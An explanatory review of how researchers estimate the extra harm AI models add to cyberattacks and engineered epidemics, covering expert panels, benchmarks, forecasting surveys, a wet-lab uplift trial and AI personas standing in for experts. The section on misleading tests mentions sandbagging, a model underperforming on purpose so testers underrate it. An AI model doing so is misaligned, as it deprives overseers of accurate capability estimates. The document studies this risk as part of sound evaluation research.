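Joining the values in the right-hand column with straight lines gives the simplest version of the curve. If the hardest task a model could solve were halfway between the last two, the estimate would be 53%. Murray and colleagues fitted a smoother curve that gives less weight to points on which the experts disagreed. They concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

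Nobody in the workshop believed the average of 58%, however. For the hardest task, the experts in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in group B answered 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that the exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real attacks involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. With all other factors fixed, the expected harm would nearly triple under group A's answer and rise by half under group B's.

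More precise test scores would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what success in the exercises shows. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind won't help, and that researchers need tests closer to what attackers do. The format also contributed to the split, because each group discussed the tasks only among themselves, so one persuasive argument could sway the whole group.

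The shape of the curve is doubtful too. Group A's average estimate dropped from the second task to the third, although the third had taken the fastest team about three times as long. One expert explained that the third task seemed more tedious than creative. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which may account for part of the upward slope.

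In the later ransomware study, the estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant to the study's risk factors or because its five tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

### From biological skills to epidemics

Analysts of biological risk have fewer past cases and poorer measurements. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts find it hard to quantify what AI adds, or even to set a credible baseline, because the data are uncertain and laboratory work requires hands-on knowledge. Researchers have therefore mostly estimated the probability of a disaster directly from a test result.

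The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its July 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then under 13 hypothetical results of AI tests. The median expert's unconditional estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026 on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

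The survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. In the experts' view, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

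Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The early date also affects the risk estimate, because a forecast without conditions has to be an average of the forecasts with and without the capability, weighted by the probability of each case. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must therefore think the capability is at most 20% likely, and should move to 1.5% on learning that it has arrived.

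Later forecasters did not obviously do this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes another survey by the institute, which began after the o3 result was public. The 77 participants estimated the risk of a similar but slightly more broadly defined outbreak in 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. They were not the same people as the earlier forecasters, and some may not have known about o3. But the survey raises the possibility that people give a test result more weight when it is hypothetical than after it has happened.

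Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes a longer route from test to risk. The scenario is narrower: one person, or a very small group, deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would get past the remaining obstacles without being stopped
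- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The indicators are two hypothetical trials. In one, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. In the other, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. If AI passes both and nobody adds safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

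Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and 0.15% to about 13% with them, so the ranges overlap widely. The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than this overlap suggests, because an error such as overestimating how many people would attempt an attack would raise both figures by a similar factor. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is only mild support, since they were reviewing Righetti's model and reasoning.

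Righetti gives 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI capabilities and 14,000 with them, but these appear to be medians from a simulation rather than averages. The range around the 2,000 runs from 146 to 35,000. If the results are symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about 9,000, because a few enormous epidemics would account for most of the deaths.

### A trial that contradicted the forecasts

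The later survey by Parry and colleagues had the unusual advantage that some of its forecasts could soon be checked. The nonprofit Active Site was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

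The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) did. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, but it doesn't support a large one.

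The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on which indicator is used. On the written virology test, the models of mid-2025 had reached a level that the earlier panel associated with a fivefold increase in risk. But in the trial, which is closer to what an attacker would have to do, the models gave novices no measurable help and fell far short of Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither result describes the risk from current ones.

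After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median risk estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave estimates for a new curve relating risk to the results of a future trial. Their median would be 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The estimated risk rises proportionally less than the success rate, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

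Surveys and trials take months, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* has several AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute reports that the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. But catastrophes are too rare to provide many outcomes for scoring the risk forecasts, and accuracy on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that those forecasts are accurate.

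### Counting what an attack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) assess cyberattacks by the money, time and scarce skills they require instead of by their probability. They argue that these requirements prevent many attacks, so the main danger is that AI greatly reduces them in the most demanding phases.

To find those phases, the researchers, at Google DeepMind, chose 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. Ten of Google's security experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take a typical Google specialist without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

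Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. If AI halved the cost of preparing the tools, an average attack would be 18% cheaper. Even if AI eliminated that cost, 64% of the total would remain. The dollar figures are sensitive to outliers, however. For the final phase, in which attackers carry out what they came to do, the average cost is $525,000 with one exceptional case and $16,500 without it.

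Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that required the skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection but only about 6% of attempts at exploiting software weaknesses. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

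These success rates don't measure how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. The framework calls for a score that does, but instead of that score the published results give a chart of where AI might reduce the cost. An analyst would also have to estimate how many more attacks lower costs would lead to. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk and don't require converting time, money and knowledge into one unit, but they accept that cost may be a simpler way to express uplift. Cost could also help experts estimate the number of attempts, on which the ransomware panel disagreed widely.

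### Worn-out, missing and misleading tests

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Cybench moved quickly toward saturation. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55% and 60% by October 2025. The best BountyBench score that Murray and colleagues used, also from October 2025, was 12.5%.

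A 2025 curve can remain valid as models score higher, because the experts were asked about hypothetical models of every level. But the estimates for those models come from further right on the curve, towards the hardest tasks, where the pilot's experts disagreed most. A model that solves every task is at the end of the curve, and the curve's last value is at best a lower bound. Two models with perfect scores get the same estimate even if one is far more capable, so the analyst then needs a harder test and a new round of questions for the experts.

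Some steps had no suitable test. Murray and colleagues found that no benchmark for deceiving people met their criteria, so they used Cybench or BountyBench and left the experts to extrapolate. This probably contributed to the ransomware experts' disagreement about whether victims would pay.

A score can also be too low because the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. When Cybench's developers tested eight models without guidance, none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute later tested some of the same models with its own supporting software, and they reliably solved most of the tasks that had taken the fastest team up to 32 minutes, which changed their place on the curve. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and testers could mistake this for a lack of ability.

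Either problem affects every risk factor that depends on the score. Suppose three steps of an attack all follow the pilot's average curve, and tests place a model at the third task when it can solve the fifth. Each step then gets a probability of 35% instead of 58%, and the estimated chance that all three succeed is 4.4% instead of 19.7%.

The simulation can instead sample the model's capability level, with a 30% chance that the tests missed the real level in this way. The estimate for the three steps is then 9%, about twice the figure from the test score alone, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the tests were wrong. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such under-testing to matter more than any other number in a full set of risk models, but their published models assume that the test results are accurate.

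## Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks and their results

In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues built risk models for nine kinds of attack and estimated how much AI changes the yearly damage from each. Human experts made estimates for only one, ransomware against small businesses. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts to make estimates for the other eight. It also made estimates for the ransomware model, for comparison with those of the human experts.

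| | Scenario | Attackers (RAND level) | Typical target | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | An amateur with up to $1,000 (1) | Small firm or regional bank | Higher |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 (2) | Clinic, law firm or school | Higher |
| 3 | Selling stolen access to other criminals | One to three people with about $10,000 (2) | Small or medium-sized firm | Higher |
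| 4 | Knocking online services offline | About ten professionals with up to $1 million (3) | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Higher |
| 5 | Ransomware, small target | About ten people with about $1 million (3) | Firm with revenue of $10–50 million | Higher |
| 6 | Ransomware, large target | About ten people with about $1 million (3) | Firm with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Lower |
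| 7 | Sabotage, small target | A leading cyber-capable institution (4) | Electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Higher |
| 8 | Sabotage, large target | A leading cyber-capable institution (4) | Electricity company with 7–9 million customers | Higher |
| 9 | Espionage | A leading state's top-priority unit (5) | Large weapons and aerospace contractor | Lower |

Murray and colleagues paired Scenario 5 with 6 and Scenario 7 with 8 to look for signs that AI lets the same attackers take on bigger victims. Scenario 3 was difficult to model because the seller of stolen access does little damage directly. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the access, and they could estimate that harm only roughly.

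The researchers divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 broad stages, such as gaining entry. They considered drawing a detailed tree for one typical network instead, but networks vary too much and little data exists on any particular design. Using broad stages keeps the models small but makes the questions harder for experts to answer, because an attacker may go through the same stage several times and the expert has to give a single probability that covers every repetition.

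### Setting the baselines

The baseline describes attackers whose AI is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task. Murray and colleagues drew on reports by security companies, police and government agencies, mostly from the previous two or three years, before many criminals had adopted AI. A specialist then reviewed each model. The published workings for scenario 5 show how much the process relied on judgement.

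The researchers started from about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from a larger operator. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of the 200 attacked small businesses (80), that 40% of the 80 both encrypted and stole data (32), and that 29% of the 32 got in by the route the scenario describes. This leaves about ten groups, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

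The second 40% came from one of several conflicting sources. Others found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although those figures may include thefts without encryption. If the share were 90%, there would be 21 groups instead of ten, and the baseline risk would double.

The researchers estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. They got 150 from the group's working hours, 350 from past records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep the members motivated. They chose 200. The estimate of 350 assumes that each member of a ten-person group succeeds three or four times a year and that one attempt in ten works. But most of the records count successes per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole group. If an affiliate is also a whole group here, the same records suggest about 35 attempts a year, below the researchers' lower bound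 of 75.

Nine steps can fail, with best guesses between 50% and 90%, and together they give a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Four-fifths of this is the cost of recovery, and the rest is the ransom, averaged over the 30% of victims who pay and the 70% who don't. The baseline risk is therefore

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

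As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the model's ransom payments to cover all the affiliates they thought were active. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up most of the harm, and it could miss errors that cancel out, such as underestimating the number of groups while overestimating how many attempts each one makes.

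A wrong baseline distorts the dollar figures more than the uplift. If AI raises the number of groups by half, the ratio to the baseline is 1.5 whether the true baseline is 10 groups or 20. For this reason, Murray and colleagues present most of their results as ratios to the baseline.

### What "state of the art" and "saturated" mean

The researchers report results for two levels of AI. "State of the art" means the best published benchmark results in October 2025, which are now more than a year out of date. "Saturated" means a model that can reliably solve essentially every task in both benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

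To place a real model on the scale, the researchers had to name the hardest task it could solve. On BountyBench, the best AI agent had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks from 1 upward for as long as the total didn't exceed 113. They reached 14, with a total of 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. Experts who imagined an AI that could solve only the 14 easiest tasks were therefore imagining something quite unlike the real agent.

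### Where the estimates rose

The estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and the estimates at saturation were higher still. At the October 2025 level, the estimate rose most for phishing. In its written reasons, Claude mentioned that AI could already personalise messages and gather information about their recipients. For sabotage of large infrastructure, it wrote that existing AI could not help much with the most sophisticated work but a model at saturation probably could.

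Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems because the results share one AI model, one set of personas and two benchmarks. A mistaken assumption about how useful AI is to criminals could therefore raise all of them together. Asking for an "uplift" estimate may also have implied that there was some uplift.

The uncertainty within a scenario is also very large. These are the AI-generated estimates of yearly damage for scenario 5:

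| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value nearly doubles between the two levels, but the ranges mostly overlap. The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. Murray and colleagues compare averages, which depend much more on the high end of the distribution than peaks do.

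The researchers divided the increase among the four risk factors. The factor that contributed most in some scenarios was negligible in others, or even fell. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main contributor. Claude wrote that more attempts would attract the police and require more equipment, and that AI does little to help with either. Among the stages of an attack, AI tended to help most with gaining entry, running the attackers' software and doing the final damage, but this also varied a lot.

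The attackers' level of skill didn't predict how much AI helped them. The amateurs in scenario 1 had the largest increase, but the other eight scenarios followed no clear pattern. Amateurs might gain most because they have most to learn, or elite teams because they can get more out of the tools. The results are weak evidence against either theory, because the scenarios also differ in their targets and types of attack. The only amateurs commit invoice fraud and the only top-level state unit steals weapons designs, so the effect of skill can't be separated from the effect of the crime.

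The two pairs of scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI opens up larger targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of groups attacking small firms rose with AI capability, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers targeting large electricity companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, particularly between October 2025 and saturation. But successful attacks per year grew less against the large companies than against the small ones, so more attackers might try without many more succeeding.

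A ratio to the baseline is also a poor way to detect the most worrying case, in which AI lets amateurs attack something they never attack today, such as a uranium plant. Because the baseline is then zero attackers and zero attempts, the increase can't be expressed as a multiple of it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to estimate the new numbers from scratch.

### Five personas and one model

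The researchers used AI to produce estimates because the nine models need thousands of them, far more than the researchers could collect from human experts. The five personas are a network defender, an engineer who takes malicious software apart, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each has a short description that gives its job, background, way of reasoning and bias.

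For each estimate, the researchers gave Claude a persona, the baseline and a benchmark task. They asked it to divide the task into steps and judge their difficulty, consider what an AI with that ability could do, make a first estimate, think through what the estimate's range would imply, and then give a final answer. They used only one round because a second, in which each persona received the others' answers, made little difference in early trials. A human specialist checked all the estimates for implausible values.

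Some of the personas lean towards caution by design. The network defender's description includes "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", the engineer's stresses the complexity of the technical work, and the compliance officer's includes risk aversion and a strong emphasis on security controls. None of the five is a former criminal or tests defences by attacking them. These choices may partly explain why the simulated panel was less worried than the human one, although Murray and colleagues don't report trying other sets of personas.

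### How the AI's answers compared with the humans'

In Scenario 5, the AI's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step succeeds, were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%.

These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If estimates of the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker are both 70% too low, their product is too low by 91%, or a factor of about 11. Murray and colleagues found that the human and simulated panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, and the human estimates were always higher.

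At the October 2025 level, the human experts' estimates of harm were higher than the AI's, even though the experts' Cybench task implied a weaker model. The experts had been shown five Cybench tasks and the AI ten, so the researchers had to use different tasks to represent the same real model. The task used for the AI had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes to solve, and the one used for the experts had taken 11 minutes.

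A few high answers pulled up the humans' average, so the typical human expert differed from the AI by less than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues say the AI's estimates were in line with those of the more conservative humans and warn that it may systematically underestimate total risk. But nobody knows the true values, so the humans' estimates may have been too high.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the real ones. The human experts were divided on whether AI would help criminals get victims to pay, but almost all of the five personas answered that it would hardly matter, because payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance. They may be right, but personas of one model share everything it has learned, including its mistakes, so a narrow spread among them is a poor guide to how certain anyone should be. The human experts' estimates of total risk also had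 a longer upper tail for more capable AI, as expected when people are guessing about something they haven't seen. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern and were least uncertain for the AI of October 2025.

Some of the AI's answers contradicted each other. Harder tasks represent more capable models, so they should never lower the estimated risk, but for some risk factors they did. In scenario 5, for example, the most likely value for the chance that a victim pays falls from 34% with the AI of October 2025 to 30% at saturation.

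Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have answered according to how closely a task resembled the attack rather than how hard it was, or that its judgement of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. They also point out that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising numbers. The humans' consistency therefore does not prove that their judgement was better. But inconsistent answers make it risky to compare two levels of AI, because the result can depend on which two tasks the researchers chose.

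### Why the risk appeared to fall in two scenarios

In the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, the AI tools of October 2025 appeared to make attackers less dangerous. Claude's stated reason was that these tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. If AI lowered each of ten risk factors by 5%, the total risk would fall by 40%.

This reduction in risk is unlikely to last. A state's best hackers can stop using a tool that gets in their way, which would return them to the baseline. Claude acknowledges in its reasons for the espionage scenario that such a team could limit the friction. AI would lower the risk for long only if attackers kept using it without noticing that it hindered them.

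Murray and colleagues' second explanation is about the ranges Claude gave, not about attackers. The baseline ranges Claude was given were often wide, with a long tail of high values, but it often answered with much narrower and more symmetrical ones. This lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a most likely value of 10, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 49. The mean of the PERT distribution is then (1 + 4 × 10 + 49) / 6 = 15. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing might again give 10 as the most likely value, but with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 16. The mean is now 10, so the estimated number of attackers falls by a third. If the mean damage per attack also falls by a third, the estimated risk falls by 56%, even though the expert thinks AI makes no difference.

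The published results don't separate this effect from the friction, so the size of each is unknown. The narrow ranges are enough to explain the decreases, while friction alone is an implausible explanation. The narrow ranges also affect scenarios in which the total rose. In the models of data theft, stolen access and attacks on online services, some factors fell for the same reasons, but increases in other factors outweighed those decreases. The true increases in these models may be larger than reported.

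The error can also overstate the uplift. In scenario 5, one step has a baseline of 70% with a range of 25% to 90%, so its long tail is on the low side. A narrow answer centred on 70% would raise the average and show an uplift even if AI made no difference. There is little sign of this in scenario 5, where the simulated experts' ranges stayed wide. A simple remedy would be to have the same personas also estimate the case without AI, so that their estimating habits affected both sides of the ratio.

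### Testing the simulated experts

A comparison with nine people on one scenario can't show whether an AI's estimates are good. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of AI personas more thoroughly. They reasoned that an estimator of unknowable quantities should at least do well on similar, checkable ones, and should change its answers when given relevant evidence. Fritz is also among the cyber paper's many authors, so the test isn't fully independent.

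For the first requirement, they took three security benchmarks with published scores for between 10 and 23 AI agents. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel of five personas to predict it from the remaining scores and descriptions. The panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average score would have missed by 12 to 20 points. Two models with freely downloadable weights did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A third, which lacked extended reasoning, missed by 10.8 points on Cybench.

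The ranges were much less reliable than the best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise against treating them as confidence intervals, but the cyber models depend on ranges of this kind.

To test the second requirement, the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers. The correlation between predicted and true scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on a larger benchmark called CyberGym. (Guessing near the average of the visible scores produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average.) The estimates therefore depended on evidence. However, nearly all the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, and descriptions of the benchmarks added little, so the panels were mostly using what they knew about particular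 AI systems.

That knowledge is only distantly related to what the cyber models need. Benchmark scores are percentages, and the panel has a table of similar ones to work from. It has no such table when it estimates how many criminals will take up ransomware, and that number has no upper limit. The good results support trusting the AI's probabilities more than its quantities, as does the comparison with the nine experts.

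Lorenz and Fritz then used AI panels to repeat three studies that had surveyed human experts: Murray and colleagues' March 2025 pilot, the ransomware scenario, and a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The AI panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities. They differed most on open-ended counts and on forecasts for the distant future, where the human experts were also least certain.

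This looks much better than a tenfold gap in total risk, but the two comparisons measure different things. For the ransomware scenario, Lorenz and Fritz compared the median answers for each quantity, whereas Murray and colleagues compared average totals, which a few high answers can dominate.

Lorenz and Fritz read the AI's written reasoning and traced one persistent gap in the ransomware scenario to a question that was unclear about what the expert should take as given. When they reworded it and asked again, the estimates became consistent. Finding this out from a human panel would have taken another round of work from nine people. Some of the disagreement between humans and AI, and perhaps among the humans, was therefore about what the question meant.

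### Using the results

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and write that these should not be "used directly for decision making without further validation". They think the models can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first.

Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable than comparisons between the steps of one attack. Step comparisons rest on probabilities, on which the AI and human experts largely agreed. Scenario comparisons are less reliable because the effect of the narrow ranges depends on how skewed each baseline was. Scenario 6, for example, probably came out below the baseline because of the method, so that result is weak grounds for a government to spend less on protecting large firms.

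The calculations may be more useful than the results. The baseline for scenario 5 gives a source or a stated guess for every number, so a reader can see that the count of ten groups depends on a disputed figure of 40%. An insurer or police force with better records could replace that figure and recalculate the damage without deciding how much AI helps.

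## Whether breaking a risk into steps improves the estimate

The ransomware estimate for small firms multiplies the number of groups, the number of attacks each group attempts, the chances of passing each of nine steps, and the cost of a successful attack. An analyst could instead describe an AI model to experts and ask how much damage criminals will do with it in the next year. If the answers to that one question were more accurate, breaking the risk into steps would still help to explain it, but asking directly would be the better way to estimate the damage.

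SaferAI's researchers debated this alternative in 2026 with a commenter named Fabien, under a summary of their method on the online forum LessWrong. Fabien expected asking experts directly for the total to work better, because they could use everything they know about an AI model, whereas SaferAI's panel had to reason from benchmark tasks. Experts who estimate the total could also allow for things the equation leaves out, such as criminals rushing into a profitable crime, companies spending more on security after heavy losses, or a government stepping in. Fabien thought that a single such omission could matter more than all the careful work on the steps. Fabien believed experts should still explain their reasoning and look at data on narrow questions, but only as evidence for a judgement about the whole risk.

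Jakub Krys replied for SaferAI that experts in its workshops had found narrower questions easier to reason about. The experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently, so if they were asked a broad one, each might be estimating a different scenario. A single overall estimate also doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which a defender needs to know.

Krys added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien considered this a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, some of them must reject how the organisers combined the steps, and the published figure doesn't show their objection. Krys answered that the experts might be picturing different scenarios when they think about the total. An analyst could find out by showing experts the total their own answers imply and asking anyone who rejects it what is missing.

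Krys conceded that SaferAI didn't know whether asking easier questions still helps once the answers are combined. That depends on whether the errors cancel. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and estimates of ten factors are each typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3. If the ten errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2.3. If they are all in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of nearly 14. A correlation of just 0.08 between the errors (measured on a logarithmic scale) is enough to remove the advantage over the direct estimate, and an expert who overestimates AI at one step will probably overestimate it at others.

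The argument stopped there for lack of evidence. Krys wanted to try both approaches and use the broad estimates to correct the detailed ones, but SaferAI had not had the time to do this or the money to pay the experts.

### Experiments on dividing a question

Krys cited older research favouring narrow questions, including a 1996 study by Don Kleinmuntz and colleagues, but acknowledged that it might not apply to AI risk models. That study was about conditioned estimates, in which people judge how likely an event is under different conditions and a formula averages the answers. For example, if there is a 30% chance of rain, and a match has a 90% chance of cancellation in the rain and 10% otherwise, the overall chance of cancellation is 34%. Adding more conditions to an average doesn't push it in any particular direction, whereas an attack model multiplies the probabilities of its steps, so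 each extra step lowers the estimate unless that step is certain to succeed.

Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate a number more accurately by multiplying estimates of its parts (*Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?*, 1994). For example, a person might estimate how many cigarettes people in a country smoke in a year by multiplying the number of smokers by the number of cigarettes each smokes in a day, and then by 365. In the experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Multiplying parts improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure of. On other problems it often made the estimates worse.

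This supports dividing up quantities that can be very large and that experts find hard to picture, such as the number of attacks in a year. It gives less support to splitting a 50% probability into several smaller steps. The problems also had known answers, and people usually had some experience of the parts, which isn't true of criminals using an AI model that doesn't yet exist.

In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin found no such benefit. They had people give probability distributions for uncertain quantities, both directly and by first estimating the parts. Dividing the question made the distributions neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Their experiment is closer to AI risk modelling in one respect, because Murray and colleagues also ask experts for ranges, not only best guesses.

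Breaking the task into steps has worked better in business forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes software that guided people to identify the trend and the seasonal pattern in past data before they made a forecast. People who used it did significantly better than those without this guidance and about as well as statistical methods. But forecasters need a series of past figures to identify a trend, and AI risk has no such series.

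Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, studied how to predict another person's decisions, a problem that matters for AI misuse. In April 2019, they asked 96 people for the chance of each of three events in the next 30 days: British prime minister Theresa May calling an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive announcing a marijuana-based drink, and tennis player Rafael Nadal entering a hard-court competition. After answering directly, participants estimated the minimum chance of success each person would need in order to act, and that person's actual chance of success. They then answered the direct question again. Participants earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

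Suppose a participant thinks May would call an election only if she had at least a 50% chance of winning, and that her real chance is 30%. A strict rule predicts that she certainly won't call one. A softer rule divides 30 by the sum of 30 and 50, which gives a 37.5% chance that she will. A third rule, common in research on consumer choice, gives 45%. The fourth also adjusts for how much the participant knows about the subject. The strict rule did worse than the direct answers, and the other three did better.

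Much of this improvement seems to have come from moving forecasts towards 50%. The consumer-choice rule can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. The softer rules tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best, and about half of the recombined forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time. Moving forecasts towards the middle helps people who know little about an election, but it would greatly overstate a risk of one in a thousand. The experiment also had only three events, so a different three might have favoured a different rule.

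### A computer worm estimated both ways

At least one study of AI risk has asked for both kinds of estimate. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) considers malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data. Halstead and Righetti surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, mostly in 2025, before AI models became much better at this kind of work. Respondents estimated the risk with no further progress in AI, and then with AI that enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the hardest part of such a worm.

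The study's risk model has five classes of attacker. For each, it multiplies the chance that the class could launch a major worm by the chance that at least one member would want to. The model combines the five results with an OR gate and multiplies by the damage to get the expected loss. Halstead and Righetti count only the first major worm in a year, because that worm might lead to better security or inspire imitators. This avoids the feedback that worried Fabien but leaves out later attacks.

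The same survey asked two direct questions about 2026. These are the median answers:

| | No further AI progress | With the AI capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

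The ratios are fairly similar, but the amounts differ widely. If a major worm costs between $10 billion and $100 billion, the experts' 12% implies a baseline of about $2.4 billion a year, a sixth of the $15 billion they gave when asked about total damage. For superforecasters, the gap is tenfold. The question about total damage also covers smaller worms, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to account for most of the damage.

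One likely cause is the way the survey asked about the total. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage and summed the results. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion a year to the expected damage, although few people can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 5,000. An analyst who asks for the total directly therefore still has to choose how to structure the question, and that choice can change the answer as much as the structure of a risk model would.

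Halstead and Righetti consider the direct totals implausible, because worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because that average is based on only two attacks. Reaching $15 billion a year would require an attack at their rough upper limit of $150 billion every ten years on average. If that were the true rate, there would be a one in six chance of seeing no such attack in 17 years.

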